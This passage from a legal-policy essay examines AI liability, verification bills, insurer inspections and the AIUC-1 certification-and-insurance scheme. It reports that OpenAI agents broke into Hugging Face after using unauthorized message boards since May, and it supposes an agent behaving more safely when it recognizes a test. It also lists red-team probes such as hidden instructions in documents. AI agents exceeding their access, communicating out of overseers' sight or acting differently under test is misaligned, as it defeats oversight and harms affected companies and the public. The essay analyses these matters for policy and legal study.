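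I think the strongest objection is that verification and liability work well together, so there is little need to trade one for the other. Aircraft makers already face both. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same comparison in June 2026 when he called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models. Support from OpenAI and Anthropic for the Illinois audits also suggests that the largest developers will accept outside checks without a liability shield, at least when their competitors face the same rule. Smaller vendors may not, because an audit costs them more in proportion to their sales.

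SB 813 neither requires vendors to get audited nor protects them from liability if they do, a weakness that TechNet noticed early. A vendor that hires an independent verification organization gets evidence that might help or hurt it. Vendors will probably hire one only if hospitals, insurers or the state's own purchasing offices ask for an audit.

### California v. OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, which METR investigated in August. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards and that OpenAI endangered the public, according to the Los Angeles Times. No IVO existed at the time of the attack, but the arguments available to a verified developer would have depended on the version of SB 813.

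OpenAI might not have been able to use the affirmative defense of March 2025. It applied to claims for personal injury or property damage, and a state suing to protect the public may not be making either kind of claim. The certificate also had to cover the model involved, and much of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI had not released. If Hugging Face had sued for damage to its systems, and an MRO had certified that internal model, the defense would probably have succeeded.

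The state would have needed evidence to rebut the presumption of reasonable care, and METR's report contains such evidence. Some of OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May. A court could easily treat that as enough to end the presumption, and the two sides would then argue about OpenAI's safeguards as if there had been no certificate.

The enacted clause is the weakest of the three but covers the most cases. It applies whenever someone alleges that the development, modification or use of AI caused harm, including when a state sues or when the model was still in internal testing. If OpenAI had been verified, it could have shown the jury that an independent auditor had examined how it isolated test environments, and that it had fixed any problems the auditor found. It could also have pointed out that breaking a published standard does not by itself create liability.

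It could not have argued that the audit settled the matter, or that California had endorsed its models. The state would ask whether the auditor had tested the network the agents actually used, and whether the test came before or after the first message boards in May. If the audit had covered only released products, it would provide almost no evidence about this attack. If the auditor had warned that agents could reach each other, the state itself would offer the audit as evidence.

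Verification under the FRONTIER Act would have covered internal models, but the finding would have been about precautions against deaths and billion-dollar losses. An IVO could honestly have reported that OpenAI's precautions against catastrophe were acceptable a month before its agents broke into another company. The bill's incident reports might matter more in court. A developer must report a loss of control over a model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If that duty had applied in May, and OpenAI had known about the message boards, the state could ask what the company told the government and what it changed before July.

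## Insurers that inspect: from steam boilers to AIUC-1

SB 813 gives a vendor no reward for hiring a verifier. An insurer can offer lower premiums as a reward, or refuse cover until the vendor fixes the problems an inspector found. The insurer wants a thorough inspection because it pays for the accidents that a careless one fails to prevent. A group of men in Hartford, Connecticut, founded a company on that reasoning in 1866, and a San Francisco startup is now applying it to AI agents.

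### The company that looked inside the boiler

In the 1850s, boilers exploded in the United States at a rate of almost one every four days. In 1865, the boilers of the Mississippi steamer *Sultana* blew up, killing more than 1,800 people. Most people dismissed such disasters as acts of God, according to *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, published by Munich Re, the German insurer that now owns the company.

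Members of a discussion group called the Polytechnic Club thought that regular inspections could prevent many boiler explosions. Insurance would give owners a reason to let an inspector in. It would also give them some assurance that he had inspected the boiler properly, since his employer would pay if it blew up. Some members later founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company.

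The early results looked good. In *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, an 1869 notice in Scientific American, the company reported that one of the 2,500 boilers in its care had suffered slight damage that month. An inspector went to the site in Providence at once, and the company paid for the repair. But one month is little evidence, and a fair comparison would also need the accident rate among uninsured boilers.

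National totals don't help either. By a commonly repeated count, at least 10,000 boilers exploded in North America between 1870 and 1910, or about 250 a year. Roughly 90 a year exploded in the 1850s, when factories had far fewer boilers.

Insured boilers probably exploded less often than others. However, an owner who invites an inspector in is likely to be more careful than one who doesn't, and the company could refuse boilers its inspectors thought dangerous. Its customers would therefore have had fewer explosions even if no inspector had ever persuaded an owner to make a repair.

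The company may have done more good through its specifications. Munich Re says the "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for how to design, make and maintain boilers. Governments followed much later. Massachusetts wrote boiler rules after an explosion at a Brockton shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code in 1915. Explosions eventually became rare, but better steel, welded seams, the new laws and the spread of electric motors all contributed, so the insurer's effect is hard to isolate.

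### When the injured can sue the insurer

An insurer that inspects may miss a hazard, and the person hurt as a result is usually not its customer. When that person sues, American courts mostly start from section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of tort law. It requires reasonable care from anyone who takes on a service for a client and should recognize that the service is necessary to protect other people.

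The injured person must prove that the inspector was careless and that she suffered physical harm as a result. She must also prove one of three things: that the carelessness increased the danger, that the inspector had taken over a safety duty the client owed her, or that she or the client relied on the inspection. Increased danger is difficult to show, because an inspector who overlooks a cracked boiler has not made it more dangerous. Reliance is more promising. If the clinic stopped having a nurse read messages because its insurer had tested and approved the agent, the patient could argue that the insurer's mistake removed the check that would have prevented her injury.

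*Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964) alarmed the insurance industry. A construction hoist fell with workmen aboard at a Florida site where the employer's insurer had been making safety inspections. The Illinois Supreme Court, applying Florida law, upheld a verdict against the insurer. The Michigan Supreme Court took a narrower view in *Smith v. Allendale Mutual* (1981), which arose from a factory fire. It held that an insurer that inspects for its own purposes, to decide what to cover and at what price, has not undertaken a service for the client, so those inspections do not give it a duty of care to the client's workers.

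Illinois and Florida statutes now also protect insurers from liability when they give safety advice to employers under workers' compensation, the system that pays injured employees without proof of fault. An Iowa statute bars civil liability based on an insurer's workplace inspection. The usual justification, also offered for protecting certifiers, is that liability would drive insurers out of this work.

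That bargain is reasonable for workers, who get compensation whether or not they can sue the inspector. A patient gets no automatic compensation, and most of these laws were not written for patients. Iowa's might still defeat a patient's claim because a clinic is a workplace, though testing software over the internet hardly counts as inspecting a workplace.

A company that only tests and certifies can face the same kind of claim. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware refused to dismiss a claim against Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved the design of a fire extinguisher that exploded. An injured person could therefore sue an AI certifier under existing American law, but would have to prove reliance or one of the other two facts, which the French claimants against TÜV Rheinland did not have to do.

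### How insurers use a client's statements after a loss

Insurers also rely on clients' descriptions of their own safeguards. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance in 2022. In its application, the company said it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, for remote and administrative access. In May hackers attacked it with ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays. Travelers investigated, concluded that the company had used multi-factor authentication only to protect its firewall, and sued in July.

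In *Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022), Travelers asked the court to rescind the manufacturer's policy. Unlike cancellation, which only ends future cover, rescission treats the policy as if it had never existed, so the manufacturer has no cover even for the attack that led to the dispute. The manufacturer agreed to rescission within weeks, so no judge ruled on the facts. Under Illinois law, Travelers did not need to prove that the manufacturer lied, only that its written application contained a false statement that materially affected the decision to insure it.

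Cottage Health, a hospital system in California, had a similar dispute with its insurer, Columbia Casualty. In 2013 the records of about 32,500 Cottage patients became accessible on the internet. Columbia funded a $4.125 million settlement with the patients and then sued to get the money back, arguing that Cottage had not kept up the security practices described in its application, such as checking for software updates. A judge dismissed the suit in 2015 because the policy required mediation first, so the court did not decide the merits.

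Suppose the clinic tells its insurer that a nurse reads every message before it goes out, and the practice lapses in the spring. The insurer may refuse to pay for the wrong dose in June, depending on whether the clinic only gave an answer that was true when it applied or also promised to continue the practice.

Rescission may hurt the patient more than the clinic. She can use the lapse as evidence to win her negligence claim, and then find that the clinic can't pay. Some states prevent car insurers from rescinding compulsory cover at the expense of an innocent victim, but no equivalent rule applies to AI cover for clinics and software vendors.

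### Settling coverage without settling fault

A certificate can therefore determine who pays without establishing who was at fault. An insurer may cover a vendor on condition that the vendor stays certified. If the certificate was valid on the day of the accident, the insurer can't refuse the claim for lack of certification. The patient is not a party to that contract, and the contract doesn't establish that the agent was safe or the vendor careful. She still has to prove her case, unlike a British pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, whom the car's insurer must pay before fault is settled.

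She usually can't tell the jury about the insurance either. Rule 411 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars evidence that a defendant had liability insurance if it is offered to prove or disprove carelessness. So the vendor can't argue that it must have been careful because an insurer agreed to cover its agent. The rule allows the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a witness is biased. If an employee of the certifier testifies that the agent passed every test, the patient's lawyer can probably show that the certifier earns money from the vendor's insurance.

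An insurer may also refuse to cover promises that its client made to others. In *P.F. Chang's v. Federal Insurance* (2016), the insurer had paid about $1.7 million of the restaurant chain's costs after a card theft. A federal court in Arizona held that the policy did not cover another $1.9 million in card network charges, partly because the chain had accepted those charges by contract. AI vendors often promise to cover their customers' losses, and their insurance may not cover those promises.

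### Exclusions for generative AI

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI. Insurers had neither agreed nor refused to cover it, and they had not priced the risk. The industry calls this "silent" cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy language for many American insurers, issued exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add to general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injuries and property damage arising out of generative AI, which Verisk defines widely enough to include any system that writes text in response to a question.

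By November the exclusions had spread through general liability policies and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover mistakes in professional services, and most clients had not checked their policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a market split on AI with no clear standard, in which policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputes. Chris Jones, who heads a trade body for London insurers, also sees gaps in existing cover (*How AI is testing insurance cover and claims handling*, Jones, 2026).

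Errors-and-omissions policies for technology companies commonly exclude bodily injury, because general liability insurance is supposed to cover it. If the general policy now excludes injuries from generative AI, the clinic's vendor may have no cover when a patient bleeds after a wrong dose. The clinic is probably better off, since her claim against it would normally come under its malpractice insurance. Sentinel's sales page, *AI Governance Shield*, warns doctors that any insurer can attach the standard exclusion to a malpractice policy, but Verisk wrote that exclusion for general liability.

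Insurers are also selling cover that names AI. Some British insurers are adding such cover to their main commercial policies, while American ones concentrate on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. McGee (2026) reported in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* that CFC, a British underwriter, added AI to its intellectual property policy in September, after Beazley had launched its own AI cover. Armilla AI (2026), which sells stand-alone AI liability insurance backed by the Lloyd's of London market, raised its limit to $25 million per organization in January.

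The largest risks may remain uninsurable. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company had also promised to cover some customers’ losses without a cap.

### What AIUC-1 requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine a standard, audits and insurance. Its founders include an early Anthropic employee and a former METR executive. They describe the plan as a cycle in which a standard lets the insurer tell good risks from bad ones, audits show whether a company meets the standard, and lower premiums reward the companies that do.

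The standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. The reliability controls require a vendor to install safeguards against made-up answers and have a third party test them at least every three months. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* also lists an alert system that flags high-risk outputs for human review. That control might have mattered most in the clinic's case. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, and in January 2026 it added many controls for voice agents.

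A vendor and AIUC first agree on which agent to certify, what tools the agent can use and which data it can reach. AIUC's staff then compare the vendor's safeguards with the standard and help the vendor close the gaps. The process takes most companies four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

AIUC draws its tests partly from real incidents. In one, an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after buying his tickets, and a tribunal ordered the airline to honor the discount. For a customer service agent, testers might try to talk it into an unauthorized refund, hide instructions in a document it will read, or ask about a policy that doesn't exist. If the agent fails, the vendor fixes the fault and AIUC retests the agent.

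An AIUC-1 certificate lasts a year, with technical retests every quarter. This is a clear improvement on the payment card industry's yearly assessment, but a vendor that changes its agent every week would still ship about a dozen versions between tests. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) points out that AIUC has not published what happens to a vendor that fails a retest. Without a published rule, an insurer or a court can't know whether a certificate stayed valid after a failed retest.

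The assessment firm Schellman was the first outside auditor for AIUC-1 certification, and AIUC has since added others. Under the arrangement that Schellman (2026) announced in February, the auditor gathers evidence and writes a detailed report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write and revise the standard | AIUC, with advice from a group of corporate security chiefs and technical experts |
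| Accredit the auditors | AIUC |
| Find gaps and help the vendor fix them | AIUC |
| Test the agent | AIUC |
| Collect evidence about policies and controls, and write the audit report | An accredited auditor, chosen by the vendor |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Design and price the insurance | AIUC, on behalf of an insurer |
| Pay claims | The insurer |

The vendor pays a yearly fee, which the founders put at five to six figures in dollars, depending on the size of the product. A lower premium alone would rarely justify that fee. If a vendor paid $40,000 a year for insurance and the certificate cut the premium by a quarter, the vendor would save $10,000, which is less than the cheapest certificate is likely to cost. Vendors mostly buy certification because large customers want proof of safety before they sign a contract.

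In October 2026 AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which created SOC 2, began offering SOC 2 and AIUC-1 as a package. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported that they presented the package as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems. The accountant examines the company's general controls and AIUC-1 adds quarterly tests of the agent, so the package would produce evidence for both a negligence claim and a defect claim.

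### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs makes software that companies use to build voice agents for customer service and sales. In February 2026 it announced the first AIUC-1-backed policy, which covers the actions of agents that its customers deploy. ElevenLabs' agents had gone through more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. ElevenLabs credited the certificate with persuading "leading insurers" to offer the cover, but did not name them.

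Customers have built more than three million agents on the platform, each with its own instructions and data. That is about 600 agents for each of the 5,000 simulated attacks. Many of these attacks are variations on one another, so, like the reworded dose questions, they add less certainty than 5,000 independent tests would. One of AIUC's founders has said that some vendors want to certify individual deployments for individual customers, which would be closer to what the clinic needs.

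A clinic would also have to check whether the policy covers injury to patients. AIUC advertises up to $50 million of cover for problems including false answers, leaked data, infringement of intellectual property and wrong actions such as mistaken refunds. These mostly cause business losses, and cover for a patient's injury might require different wording and a different price.

### Who loses money when a certified agent fails

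AIUC's critics object that one company writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. The security researcher Zack Korman sees a conflict of interest at each step. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. He also notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit for certification.

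AIUC's founders responded to the comparison with rating agencies in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution with Nathan Labenz, who has invested in the company. They argued that rating agencies lost only their reputation when bonds failed, while AIUC has "skin in the game" because it sells insurance on what it certifies.

That is only partly true, because AIUC does not pay the claims. It is a managing general agent, a firm that designs and prices policies for an insurer in return for a commission. The insurer, which has the capital, issues the policy and pays any claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one insurer behind AIUC's policies. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, said that the insurers would tie AIUC's pay to their profit on the policies, so large losses would leave it with little or nothing. According to the promotional newsletter Why You Should Join,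 however, most of AIUC's income is a commission on premiums, and a bonus for low losses is only a possibility.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose customers pay $10 million in premiums, and AIUC gets 15 percent of that plus a fifth of whatever the insurer has left after commission and claims. In a good year, with claims of $4 million, AIUC earns $1.5 million in commission and a $900,000 bonus, and the insurer keeps $3.6 million. In a bad year, with claims of $12 million, the insurer loses $3.5 million and AIUC still earns its $1.5 million commission. AIUC gets no bonus, but it loses none of its own capital and its certification fees are unaffected.

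AIUC's founders say that insurers would stop working with a company that caused them large losses. That is a serious threat to a small firm that depends on a few insurers. But claims can arrive years after AIUC collects its fee for the certificate, and the threat does not arise when a vendor buys the certificate without the insurance.

Hartford Steam Boiler was different because it employed the inspectors and also paid for the explosions. AIUC's founders cite Underwriters Laboratories as another model, but the fire insurers that funded the laboratory bore the losses themselves and kept it separate from the sale of policies. The closest equivalent for AI would be an insurer that hired its own testers, or at least made AIUC pay a share of every claim.

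Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, proposed a different test of independence in November 2026. In Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, she argued that evaluators' objectivity deserves scrutiny if they helped design the controls they evaluate. She was writing about the assessments that leading developers promised in the White House accord, and she praised the offering from AIUC and the accountants. But by her test, AIUC's objectivity deserves scrutiny too, because its staff help vendors fix their safeguards and then test those safeguards. Testers normally report faults and retest, but it would be better if a different firm advised on the repair.

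The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* takes the founders' reasoning further. The IVO proposals let developers choose a verifier, but this one would require them to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risked their own capital on the assessment. The idea is strongest for ordinary accidents. Losses from the catastrophes that most worry its supporters might exceed every policy's limit, and an insurer has less reason to care about damage beyond the limit of what it must cover.

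### Few claims to learn from

There appears to be no published account of a claim paid or disputed under an AIUC-1 policy. The largest known AI payout linked to an insurance dispute is Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, which its insurance did not fully pay for, according to Sellers. That case was about the company's use of pirated books to train its models, so it is not evidence of how insurers will treat an agent's mistake.

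AIUC's founders expect companies to absorb many small losses that insurers never see. The founders offer test results as a substitute for the missing claims history, since an insurer can put a failure rate into its pricing model. But the insurer also has to know how often a test failure corresponds to a real loss, and how large that loss is. Until claims arrive, nobody can check whether certified agents do less harm than others, or whether the premium discount matches the difference.

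### Do insurers make their clients safer?

The best evidence comes from underground fuel tanks. American environmental law requires their owners to show that they can pay to clean up leaks. Many states ran funds that paid for cleanups and charged every owner the same price. Michigan replaced its fund with private insurers, which charged more for old or poorly protected tanks. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that the change cut the frequency of leaks by more than 20 percent and estimated that it prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years.

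Monitoring can also reduce risk. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied an American car insurer that offered discounts to drivers who let it record how they drove. The drivers became about 30 percent safer while the insurer was monitoring them. An AI agent that recognizes its quarterly test could likewise behave more safely while being tested, but that would benefit people less.

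The strongest study of inspection itself is Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), which examined government inspections in California. The state's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, and the study compared them with similar workplaces that the agency had not picked. Random selection avoids a problem with the boiler figures, which is that careful owners may have been more likely to have their boilers inspected. Injury claims were 9.4 percent lower at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries was 26 percent lower.

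Other research is less encouraging. Baker and Griffith interviewed people who buy and sell insurance for company directors for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), and found that insurers did almost nothing to improve how their clients ran their businesses. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that American laws requiring car insurance reduced the number of uninsured drivers but increased traffic deaths, presumably because insured drivers took less care. Abraham and Schwarcz review the wider literature in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) and argue that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to reduce harm, and can make money by pricing it instead.

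An insurer of fuel tanks or cars can see the precautions its customers take, has thousands of similar customers, and learns about losses fairly soon. An insurer of directors' decisions has none of these advantages, and AI agents fall somewhere between. Testers can try an agent thousands of times, which nobody can do with a board of directors, but the product keeps changing and there is almost no claims data. AIUC-1 could plausibly reduce common failures such as leaked data and unauthorized refunds within a few years, but there is much less reason to expect it to reduce rare and serious harm.

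The insurance mainly affects whether anyone can pay the clinic's patient. Her lawyer should ask early for both companies' policies and applications, because a generative AI exclusion in a policy, or a false answer on an application about whether a nurse reads the messages, could leave her with a judgment she can't collect.
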